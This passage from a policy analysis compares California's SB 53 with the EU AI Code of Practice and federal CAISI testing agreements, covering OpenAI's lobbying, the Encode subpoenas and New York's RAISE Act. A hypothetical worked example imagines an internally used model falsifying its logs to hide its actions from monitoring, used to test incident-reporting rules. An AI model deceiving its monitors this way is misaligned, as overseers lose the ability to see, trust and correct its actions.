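In its 2024 letter, OpenAI had told California to leave frontier safety to the federal government. Lehane's letter instead gave the state a leading role. He wrote that California "is most effective when it sets the path for other states and countries". If Newsom was interested, he wrote, OpenAI "would be excited to consider being the first to sign onto" a "California Approach" that reinforced the federal and European standards.

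OpenAI promised only to consider signing the California Approach, and Lehane did not describe what it would contain. A developer that had signed the Code would already have counted as compliant in California, so signing the California Approach too would have added nothing unless it had duties of its own, and Lehane proposed none.

*The Safe Harbor Trap* called the offer hollow but shared the hope that California would lead, noting that the state's rules on vehicle emissions and privacy had often driven national and global standards. Those rules had influence because California set and enforced its own requirements, whereas Lehane was asking it to lead by accepting requirements that others had set. If other states had copied the arrangement, a company could have satisfied them all by signing the European Code. That would have ended the patchwork OpenAI complained of, but none of those states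 could then have enforced its own rules against signatories.

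## Would the EU code or a federal agreement have done the work of SB 53?

The EU Code of Practice would have committed companies to much of what SB 53 requires them to do internally, and some of its demands go further than California's. But nearly all of the resulting information would have gone to EU regulators in Brussels. A federal testing agreement would have covered almost none of what SB 53 requires. Under Lehane's proposal, a developer needed only one of the two.

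Lehane said the EU Code resembled California's planned rules, but he never argued that a federal agreement with CAISI resembled anything in the state's bill. For that option, he relied on the government's expertise in testing.

### What OpenAI had signed

OpenAI's federal agreement dates from August 29, 2024, the day California's legislature gave final approval to SB 1047. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute, now called CAISI.) OpenAI would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. OpenAI and the institute would study how to measure capabilities and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart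 to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memorandums were not legally binding.

In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said the government had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan, and announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson called OpenAI's partnership "ongoing" under an updated memorandum, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI made two more voluntary promises to the federal government that year. In June it said it would comply with President Trump's executive order on reviewing models before release, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review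 its AI models before release*. In September it joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia in signing a White House accord on safety practices, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

OpenAI had signed the Code by August 1, 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company signs by emailing a completed form to the Commission. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI appears on the list of signatories without qualification, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Lehane did not say which chapters a developer would have to sign to satisfy California, but only the safety and security chapter covers the same subjects as SB 53.

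### The provisions compared

The table compares SB 53 as Newsom signed it with the safety and security chapter and with NIST's public descriptions of the federal agreements. The chapter's text is in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. "Stricter" and "weaker" are relative to SB 53, and "silent" means that the chapter or NIST's descriptions contain no such duty.

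| SB 53 duty | EU Code, safety and security chapter | CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it | Stricter on content, equal on yearly review, weaker on publication. The EU's AI Office receives the full text; the public receives a summary only if necessary | Silent |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Stricter on content, weaker on publication. The AI Office receives a detailed report; the public receives a summary only if necessary | Silent on publication, but the government can test the model itself |
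| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Mostly stricter. Reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days; no 24-hour rule | Silent |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use, by default every three months | Weaker. Developers must assess internal use, but the regular reports to the AI Office concern models on the market | Silent, though CAISI tests some unreleased models |
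| Protect whistleblowers | Weaker. Protections appear only as examples of a "healthy risk culture" | Silent |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Silent on public statements | Silent |
| Pay civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Silent. The Commission enforces the AI Act, which the Code helps companies follow | Silent |

### Where the Code asks for more

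Like SB 53, the Code lets a company choose its own capability thresholds, but it sets more detailed requirements for them. For the most serious risks, the thresholds must be measurable, and at least one must be above the current model's capabilities. The company must estimate when it will have a model that crosses the next threshold, and it must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests.

Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as holding the model back, restricting it or recalling it. SB 53 has no such rule, so a company could publish an alarming assessment and release the model anyway, provided its own framework allowed this. The Code is closer here to SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, which OpenAI had opposed a year before signing the Code. But the Code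 leaves the first judgment about acceptable risk to the company, whereas a court could have made its own judgment under SB 1047.

The Code also requires more detailed reports than SB 53, which asks for summaries. The Code's Model Report must contain all the test results that matter for understanding the model's risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must also explain in detail why it thinks the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. A signatory must usually send the AI Office an updated report every six months for its most capable models on the market.

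If someone stole a frontier model's weights, a signatory to the EU code would have five days to tell the AI Office, while SB 53 would require a report only if the theft resulted in death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The California bill was broader when Lehane wrote. Later amendments limited some categories of incident to those that do actual harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

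*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reached a similar view. It compared nine state, international and company frameworks through June 2026 and found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law. The EU's strictest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. The true numbers may be higher because these are outsiders' estimates. The Code also covers large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behavior, which SB 53 leaves out.

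SB 53 usually gives companies 15 days to report an incident, the same as the longest deadline in the EU Code. California's deadline is shorter only when lives are at imminent risk. CSIS also says companies have longer to report incidents in Europe than under most US bills, but that isn't true of SB 53.

Lehane's claim of similarity was therefore fair, even modest, as a description of what a company must do to assess and limit risk.

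### What Californians would not have seen

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and risk summaries. The Code requires them to publish summarized versions only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The chapter does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the company presumably decides first. The AI Office could disagree, and the Code is meant to be interpreted in line with its safety purpose. Under the Code, a company does not have to publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed.

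The major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but a company that publishes by choice can stop.

The EU code also leaves a gap on internal use. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including risks from their own use of it, but the Model Report isn't due until the model goes on the market. A company could use a powerful model internally for months before the AI Office received a report on it. Under SB 53, the state would normally receive a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use within three months.

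The Code's whistleblower provisions are thin. Its "examples" of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against staff and telling them each year about the company's whistleblower policy. CSIS explains that these examples reinforce an EU whistleblowing directive that it considers strict. But in a statement published with the chapter, the experts who chaired its drafting pointed to the "limitations of current legal protections" and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. Either way, European law would probably have done little for an engineer in San Francisco. SB 53 lets such an engineer sue. Once the engineer shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway.

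SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but the Commission could not begin enforcing the rules behind the Code until August 2, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A signatory excused by California would therefore have gone seven months without a regulator in either place that could compel it to comply. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU rules. But once enforcement begins, the Commission can demand information and access to models and can recall them, which goes well beyond a $1 million fine under SB 53.

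Finally, the Code requires reports only on models that reach the European market. If a signatory withheld a new model from Europe, as Meta had done, but released it in California, it would not have to send a Model Report to the AI Office or, under Lehane's proposal, to California.

### What a federal agreement covers

The federal agreements provide for government testing of models, and SB 53 does not. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST. Developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards so that evaluators can see what the model is capable of. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

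But such a test measures what a model can do, while SB 53 is mostly about what the company does in response. NIST's announcements mention no duty to write a safety framework, report incidents or protect employees. They describe the results of testing as feedback and "voluntary product improvements". A company could receive a worrying result from CAISI, change nothing, and still keep its agreement.

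The federal agreement could have supported SB 53 without replacing it, since OpenAI could have listed its CAISI tests in the disclosures about outside assessors that the law requires.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has a CAISI testing agreement but has not signed the Code. Its published framework promises that a person will review any sensitive action by its most capable model. On March 1 the company drops this safeguard and tells nobody. On June 1 its engineers discover that the model, which the company uses internally, has been falsifying its logs to hide its actions from the monitoring system. The deception did not happen in a test, and it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. SB 53 makes this kind of deception a reportable incident even though nobody has been hurt.

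Under SB 53, the company had to publish the changed framework, with its reasons, by March 31. It has until June 16 to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If it does neither, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for each failure. The company may also be committing a third violation by no longer doing what its published framework says. It might answer that it is following its new framework, but then the description on its website is false. Penalties for three violations would total at most $3 million, or 0.15% of the company's revenue.

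California would first have to find out about the incident. An engineer responsible for managing such risks could go to the attorney general, and the law would protect that engineer from retaliation. If the company did report the incident, the Office could pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The public would see only anonymized information in a yearly summary. SB 53 would not let the state order the company to shut the model down.

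Under deemed compliance, California would treat the company as having met the state's requirements because of its CAISI agreement, so the attorney general could not sue it for the unpublished change or the unreported incident. The engineer would also be in a weaker position, because California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a violation of the law, and there might be no violation to report. The attorney general could perhaps use general laws against deceptive business practices if the website had misled customers, but that case would be harder to bring.

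CAISI might never hear of the incident. If the company chose to mention it, CAISI could not fine the company, and nothing in NIST's descriptions would require CAISI to tell California.

If the company had signed the EU Code, it would have to send the AI Office the revised framework, with an explanation of the change, within five business days of approving it, much sooner than in California. It is less clear whether it would have to report the falsified logs. The Code's reporting deadlines apply to deaths, serious harm, serious cybersecurity breaches and similar events, but not to deception that harms nobody. Such deception might count as a "near miss", which can oblige a company to reassess its framework. If somebody had died, the company would have had 10 days to report, compared with 15 in California. The Code would not require the company to send any of these reports to California's Office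 of Emergency Services.

### The critics' case

*The Safe Harbor Trap* emphasizes that both routes are voluntary. A company can leave a federal agreement, and the Code is not itself a law. According to the essay, California would have granted immunity based on a promise and kept "fewer enforcement levers than the European Union chose to retain".

Under the Commission's rules, signatories show that they comply "by adhering to the code", so a signature alone does not count as compliance. A company that signs the Code and then ignores it still has to answer to the Commission under the AI Act. Lehane therefore wanted California to give a signature more credit than the Commission does.

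The essay also argues that the Code is weaker on transparency because companies mostly give information to regulators and customers on request and need not publish it. But the relevant part of the Code is the safety chapter, which requires companies to send their frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office without being asked. The essay's conclusion still holds, because EU law keeps what the AI Office receives confidential and companies must publish only under certain conditions.

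Confidentiality is a weaker objection for incident reports, because California also keeps those from the public. But California's own officials read them. The Code's drafters urged the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions, but the chapter has no procedure for passing a report to an American state.

Critics also say that Californians could not enforce either arrangement. This is true, but ordinary Californians cannot enforce most of SB 53 either. Deemed compliance would have taken enforcement power from the attorney general, whom Californians elect.

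On the federal side, the essay warned that CAISI focuses on national security, that its tests may be classified, and that it need not publish the results. Later events have supported this warning. In June 2026, officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked the center's staff to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the center's independence. By then the center had the new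 name used in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Lehane could not have foreseen these events in August 2025, but they show what California would have been depending on if federal agreements had satisfied its law. The administration renegotiated the agreements, changed the center's mission and restricted its publications, and it did not need to consult the state.

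Lehane's point about capacity also looks weaker for Europe than for Washington. Under the Code, companies and their outside evaluators do the testing, and the AI Office mainly reads the results. On the day the Code was published, the experts who led the drafting warned that the Office needed many more technical staff, and recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

### The best reply

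One argument for OpenAI's proposal is that it would reduce duplicate reporting. A single fatal incident could require a report to the EU within 10 days and another to California within 15, on different forms and under different definitions. From 2027, New York will also require a report within 72 hours, and other states may follow. The people who write these reports are often the ones who should be dealing with the incident.

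Reporting an incident to both California and the EU would add some work, but probably not much for a company of OpenAI's size. California's incident form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The first European report covers similar facts and more, so a company could write that one and copy from it.

A better argument is that the Code is more detailed. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called its safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. If California cares more about what happens inside the companies than about who reads the reports, it might reasonably prefer firms that follow the Code to firms that meet only SB 53's minimum. A rule recognizing the Code might also have attracted new signatories, and Meta would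 have been an obvious candidate. This argument applies only to developers that follow the Code, not to the CAISI route, which has no comparable set of duties.

Mutual recognition is also common in other fields. The US Food and Drug Administration and the EU's medicines regulators rely on each other's inspections of drug factories under an agreement updated in 2017, so a plant in Ireland does not normally need separate European and American inspections of the same production line. Lehane's request follows this practice, and it would be unfair to treat the idea itself as a trick.

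But the drug agreement has conditions that Lehane's proposal lacked. The FDA assessed each EU country's inspectors before relying on them, and it can still inspect a factory itself. Regulators share their findings, and the drugs must still meet American standards. SB 53's own rule on federal incident reporting is closer to this model, because a developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it breaks California law. California could have treated the Code the same way. It could have accepted copies of the framework and reports that a company sends to the AI Office, published what SB 53 makes public, and let the attorney general sue if the company stopped sending them.

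## Did OpenAI oppose SB 53, and did it get what it asked for?

OpenAI does not seem to have taken a formal position on SB 53 before the bill became law. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom for an exemption that would have excused most large developers from California's requirements, and the state did not grant it. The final law lets developers follow federal standards in place of one state duty, the reporting of serious incidents, but on much tighter conditions than OpenAI had proposed.

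### The formal record

Before major votes, California legislative staff publish bill analyses that list supporters and opponents. OpenAI is on neither list in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which gives positions as of September 9. Two days later, OpenAI was also missing from the lists in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which listed Anthropic as a supporter.

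These lists can be wrong. The Senate's list omits Anthropic, and it doesn't name the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, as an opponent, even though Senate staff quoted the group's arguments against the bill at length. The Assembly committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the September 5 amendments. Still, it is unlikely that the staff of both houses overlooked a position taken by one of the state's best-known AI companies.

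OpenAI could have registered as "oppose unless amended", as the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet did. That position would have suited a company that wanted a large change but had not asked for a veto. OpenAI had already objected to another bill, SB 1047, by letter.

OpenAI could also have supported the bill without giving up its preference for federal rules. Anthropic wrote to the committee that frontier safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations", which is close to what OpenAI had been arguing. Anthropic backed SB 53 anyway because it expected AI to advance before Washington reached agreement. After the legislature passed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office collected praise from researchers, startup founders and nonprofit leaders in *What They Are Saying*,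 which includes nobody from OpenAI.

OpenAI first lobbied California officials in 2024, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters analysis. A company's lobbying reports in California list its total spending and the bills it lobbied on, but not which side it took, so OpenAI's spending doesn't show whether it supported or opposed SB 53.

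According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, critics of SB 53 were complaining mostly in Senator Wiener's office, whereas the year before they had complained in newspaper columns. They said the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and lead to a patchwork of state laws. The critics that Transformer named from the 2024 fight were investors and trade groups, so the article does not show what OpenAI told Wiener.

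### Conflicting accounts

On September 30, 2025, the day after Newsom signed the bill, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI "did not endorse the bill". Citing Politico, Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that neither OpenAI nor Meta had openly championed it. But GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* described the two companies as "among the largest and most vocal opponents".

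GovTech's evidence about OpenAI was a letter warning Newsom of duplicative requirements, presumably the August letter, which never mentioned SB 53. GovTech also got the law's scope wrong by describing a threshold of $100 million invested in a model, which is not in the final text. "Vocal" better describes Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who publicly attacked the law as a danger to startups. It also fits the CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, which urged Newsom to veto the bill. Lima-Strong noted that some of the big AI companies were members of such groups but did not say whether OpenAI was.

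In October, Jason Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying the company had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that Lehane went further in a LinkedIn post, writing that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 53, told her that this was deeply at odds with his experience.

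Kwon's denial is consistent with the legislature's lists, but "comments" understates the August letter, in which OpenAI asked to be excused from all of the state's requirements. The exemption would also have covered most of its American competitors. It seems fair to say that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the bill, but the evidence that it tried to defeat it is much weaker.

A year later, when OpenAI asked California for a stricter law, reporters were less careful about whether it had opposed SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the company had "previously lobbied against the legislation last year", which is defensible if asking for a blanket exemption counts as lobbying against a bill. Chen wrote that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2024, but Wiener did not introduce the bill until 2025, so Chen probably confused it with SB 1047.

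OpenAI's account also changed. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on September 9 that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53". That was true by then, because the company had declared its support on LinkedIn the month before, but it is misleading as a description of 2025. In the same post, Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four other California bills it was now backing, but he said nothing similar about SB 53.

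### The subpoenas to Encode

In early August, while SB 53 was still before the Assembly, OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, and Calvin, Encode's lawyer, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Encode had three full-time employees, and Calvin had worked the year before for a sponsor of SB 1047. A sheriff's deputy came to the door as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

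The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, over the company's original nonprofit mission and governance. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI asked for any documents about Musk's role in founding Encode, and any communications between Musk, Encode and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to a news account quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. Musk had reportedly tried to involve Zuckerberg in a bid to take over OpenAI. Calvin said that no such documents existed. Goldman reported that OpenAI also asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53.

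Calvin kept quiet until Newsom had signed the bill, because he did not want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI. On October 10 he accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics and undermine SB 53. Kwon replied the same day that Encode's support for Musk, together with funding it had not "fully disclosed", raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Kwon said that subpoenas were a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit and that delivery by a sheriff was also standard. He posted an excerpt that he said showed every request for documents.

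Kwon's explanation, as Goldman reported it, is a reasonable one for the questions about Musk, but it does not account for the request about SB 53. A company in litigation with a competitor may well want to know whether he funds the groups that file briefs on his side. But OpenAI could have asked whether Musk was funding Encode without seeking a lawyer's private messages about the bill.

Calvin's suspicion about the motive is harder to confirm. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog group on the legislature's list of SB 53 supporters. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the company wanted, in effect, a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. Encode had criticized the restructuring too. The restructuring therefore seems to have been the main reason for the subpoenas, with SB 53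 as an additional subject in Encode's case.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticized the company, writing in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that there were many productive ways to engage on something like SB 53. Helen Toner, a former board member, complained of "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in OpenAI's policy work.

The subpoenas do not appear to have changed the bill. Encode remained a co-sponsor and told OpenAI that it would not hand over anything because Musk did not fund Encode. It had heard nothing more by the time Calvin spoke to Goldman.

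### The signing-day statement

Nolan reported that when Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", which it called the most effective approach to AI safety. Its spokesperson added the caveat "if implemented correctly", according to SiliconANGLE's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill into law* (2025). By contrast, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised the law's transparency requirements and said the company was proud to have supported the bill.

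The spokesperson did not name a provision, but the most likely one is the end of section 22757.13, which deals with federal standards for incident reporting. That passage has no effect until a state office adopts a regulation under it, so the caveat would make sense there.

### Federal standards in place of state reports

In that passage, the California Legislature allowed the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal incident-reporting standard that developers can meet in place of the state's own. The federal document must set a comparable standard and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require reports to California. A developer that chooses the federal standard counts as compliant only "to the extent that" it meets that standard. The developer can later withdraw its choice, and the Office must revoke the designation if the federal document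 no longer meets the conditions.

The difference from the proposal in Lehane's August letter is easiest to see side by side.

| | OpenAI's proposal, August 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| What can replace state rules | The EU Code of Practice or a similar framework, or a safety agreement with a federal agency | A federal law, regulation or guidance document |
| Who decides that it is good enough | Nobody; it follows from the signature | The Office of Emergency Services, by regulation |
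| Required standard | None | At least substantially equivalent to California's |
| What the developer must do | Sign | Declare its intent, then meet the federal standard |
| State duties covered | "State requirements", with no stated limit | Incident reporting only |
| Breach of the substitute rules | No stated consequence | A violation of state law |

Neither of OpenAI's two routes would qualify under the law. The EU Code is not federal. A testing agreement with CAISI is not a law or regulation, and it seems unlikely to count as a guidance document because it binds or advises only the company that signs it. Even if the Office designated a federal standard, a developer using it would still have to meet all of SB 53's other duties.

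Two smaller provisions also connect the law to rules made elsewhere. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company might try to use this with a federal testing agreement, but it would have to show that the agreement was a contract and that it could not obey both the agreement and SB 53. The second provision is harmonization in the ordinary sense, because it requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions each year, to follow a federal definition to the extent that this is consistent with the law's purposes.

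The route has depended on federal rules that have been slow to come. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to evaluate advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of adverse incidents. Nearly a year later, Lehane was still calling on Congress to pass national safety requirements with clear incident-reporting rules. The Office might not have to wait for Congress, because a guidance document from a federal agency could qualify.

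### How the bill changed between July and September

Lawmakers loosened SB 53 in many ways over the summer. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had approved the July version 10 to 0, listed the concessions to the bill's opponents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, allowed developers a defense for mistaken statements made reasonably and in good faith, and barred cities and counties from making their own rules. The July bill would have made companies publish their risk assessments of models used internally, but the September text has them send the state confidential summaries instead.

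The most important provision the bill lost was the independent audit, in which outside auditors would have checked each year whether large developers had followed their own safety protocols and sent a summary to the attorney general. The digests of successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that lawmakers dropped the audit in one round of amendments and moved incident reports from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services in the next. The audit requirement was still in the bill when the Assembly's appropriations committee first heard it on August 20, but it was gone from the September 5 text.

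That timing fits with industry pressure, since Wiener said on August 27 that he was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry before the appropriations committee's vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). Removing the audits does not fit with the idea that lawmakers were simply following the governor's experts, because the Assembly committee noted that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the final law "a step forward" but wanted technically robust evaluations by third parties, which were close to the audits the legislature had just removed.

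OpenAI's letter made no request about audits. The exemption would have freed OpenAI from them along with the other requirements, so the company had some interest in their removal, but so did every other large developer. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

OpenAI did ask for relief for smaller developers, with mixed results. The higher revenue threshold meant that a developer with $300 million in revenue no longer had to publish a safety framework. But the September text imposed lighter duties on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The earlier bill would not have covered a startup with $20 million in revenue that trained a model above the computing threshold. Under the final law, that startup has these lighter duties but does not face the civil penalties.

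Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the CCIA and TechNet, had objected to the revenue test, arguing that small companies could also build dangerous models. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the working group's own warning against thresholds of this kind. Anthropic, by contrast, praised the bill for sparing smaller companies. The higher threshold was therefore what OpenAI wanted and contrary to the registered opponents' letter, but OpenAI was not the only company that wanted it. McCune, whose firm invests in startups, also acknowledged that the law had "some thoughtful provisions" for them.

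It is less clear when the clause on federal standards entered the bill. The final version of the clause cannot predate the change that put the Office of Emergency Services in charge of incident reports. But an earlier draft could have given the same power to the attorney general, and the committee did not list the clause among the changes made since July. The committee's only remark on the clause's purpose was that it might lay the framework for a national standard on incident reporting.

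The clause is the part of the law that OpenAI most plausibly influenced. In August, Lehane asked for state rules to give way to federal ones. In September, the law allowed this for one duty, and OpenAI then praised the law for harmonization with the federal government. But aligning state and federal rules was a common request, and nobody involved in drafting the clause has publicly credited OpenAI with it.

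### Lehane's claim about the governors

In May 2026, Lehane said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that he and the company's other lobbyists had been particularly effective in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors. He called governors "incredibly important" because their offices are "where the proverbial buck stops". He said Newsom and Hochul were especially sensitive to the risk that an overly strict law would cost their states some of the money to be made from AI.

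Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, rejected this. She said the governor's decisions on AI "are not engineered by any one stakeholder", and called any suggestion otherwise false and "a slap in the face" to the many people who had helped write California's laws. Politico's reporting was closer to Lehane's version, describing "substantial input from OpenAI lobbyists" and laws that largely reflected the company's preferences. Calvin agreed in the same article that OpenAI had influence, and said it had consistently worked to weaken both SB 53 and SB 1047.

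Lehane and Gallegos both had reasons to slant their accounts. A lobbyist benefits from looking effective, especially when he is about to take the same strategy to other states, and a governor's office does not want to look as if it takes instructions from a company it regulates. Lehane's description of influence through the governor's office is believable, though. Newsom had already vetoed one of Wiener's bills, and in August 2025 Wiener was trying to persuade him to sign the second, so any objection from the governor's staff would have been a problem for the bill. A company with access to those staff could have influenced the text without registering a position.

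But in the Politico article, neither Lehane nor anyone else names a provision of SB 53 that OpenAI added or removed. OpenAI's only known detailed request to Newsom was for deemed compliance by signature, and the law he signed seven weeks later did not include it.

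## What was OpenAI's position on New York's RAISE Act?

OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after Governor Hochul and legislators agreed to rewrite it on the model of SB 53. It does not appear to have taken a public position on the stricter bill the legislature passed in June. Nathan Calvin of Encode says the company worked to weaken that bill through the governor. A political fund that OpenAI's president helped finance spent about $8 million against the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

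### June to December 2025

OpenAI wrote to California about frontier safety rules in 2024 and 2025, and published or circulated the letters. No comparable letter or memorandum to New York has become public. Between the bill's passage on June 12 and the governor's decision in December, the open opposition came from investors and trade groups. Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed a lobbying campaign for a veto. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published that October, listed NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the American Innovators Network as opponents, and did not mention OpenAI. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and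 spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills.

It is unclear from New York's lobbying filings how much OpenAI spent on the RAISE Act, if anything. Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Anthropic registered to lobby in the state for the first time in July, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025).

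OpenAI probably saw the bill before it was introduced. Bores told Transformer that he had sent a draft to the leading AI companies it would affect about a year earlier, and a second draft that December, before introducing the bill. He said some companies offered "very substantive engagement" but did not name them. He complained only about venture capital groups in California, which had declined to suggest changes and then paid for a campaign to kill the bill.

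OpenAI's silence is hard to interpret. It could mean that the company was content to leave the bill to others, or that it wanted changes but had little to gain from saying so publicly while the governor could still rewrite the bill in private negotiations.

### How the sponsors used OpenAI's words and acts

Bores and his Senate co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, cited Sam Altman's statements in support of the bill. In July, Altman had warned that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and complained that the world was not taking OpenAI seriously. On July 31, the sponsors replied in the New York State Senate's *Sam Altman is Right* (2025) that "the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now" and that Altman and other AI leaders were "making the case for us".

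Altman's warning, at least as the sponsors quoted it, was about the danger, not who should regulate it. OpenAI had argued against SB 1047 on the ground that the federal government should handle weapons risks, a view consistent with being very worried about biological weapons. Still, the quotation makes it harder to dismiss the RAISE Act as a response to imaginary risks, as some opponents of these bills had done. There was also no federal law on frontier safety that OpenAI could point to instead.

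Three weeks later, in Gounardes (2025), *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, the sponsors noted that OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and many others had signed the EU Code of Practice. They said this showed that it "was always a lie" to call such safeguards impossible for advanced developers to follow. Ten days earlier, Chris Lehane had cited OpenAI's signature in his letter to Governor Newsom as a reason for California to excuse the company from the state's own rules.

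The sponsors had a point about the most controversial part of their bill, a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. The Code contains a similar rule, so OpenAI could hardly have called the idea unworkable. But under the bill, New York's attorney general could have sued a developer over its judgment of the risk, and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports was shorter than most of the Code's deadlines. A signature in the summer of 2025 also showed only that companies were willing to promise these things, because the European Commission would not start enforcing the rules for another year. The release did not address OpenAI's objection in California, which was to meeting similar requirements twice.

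### What Hochul's rewrite changed

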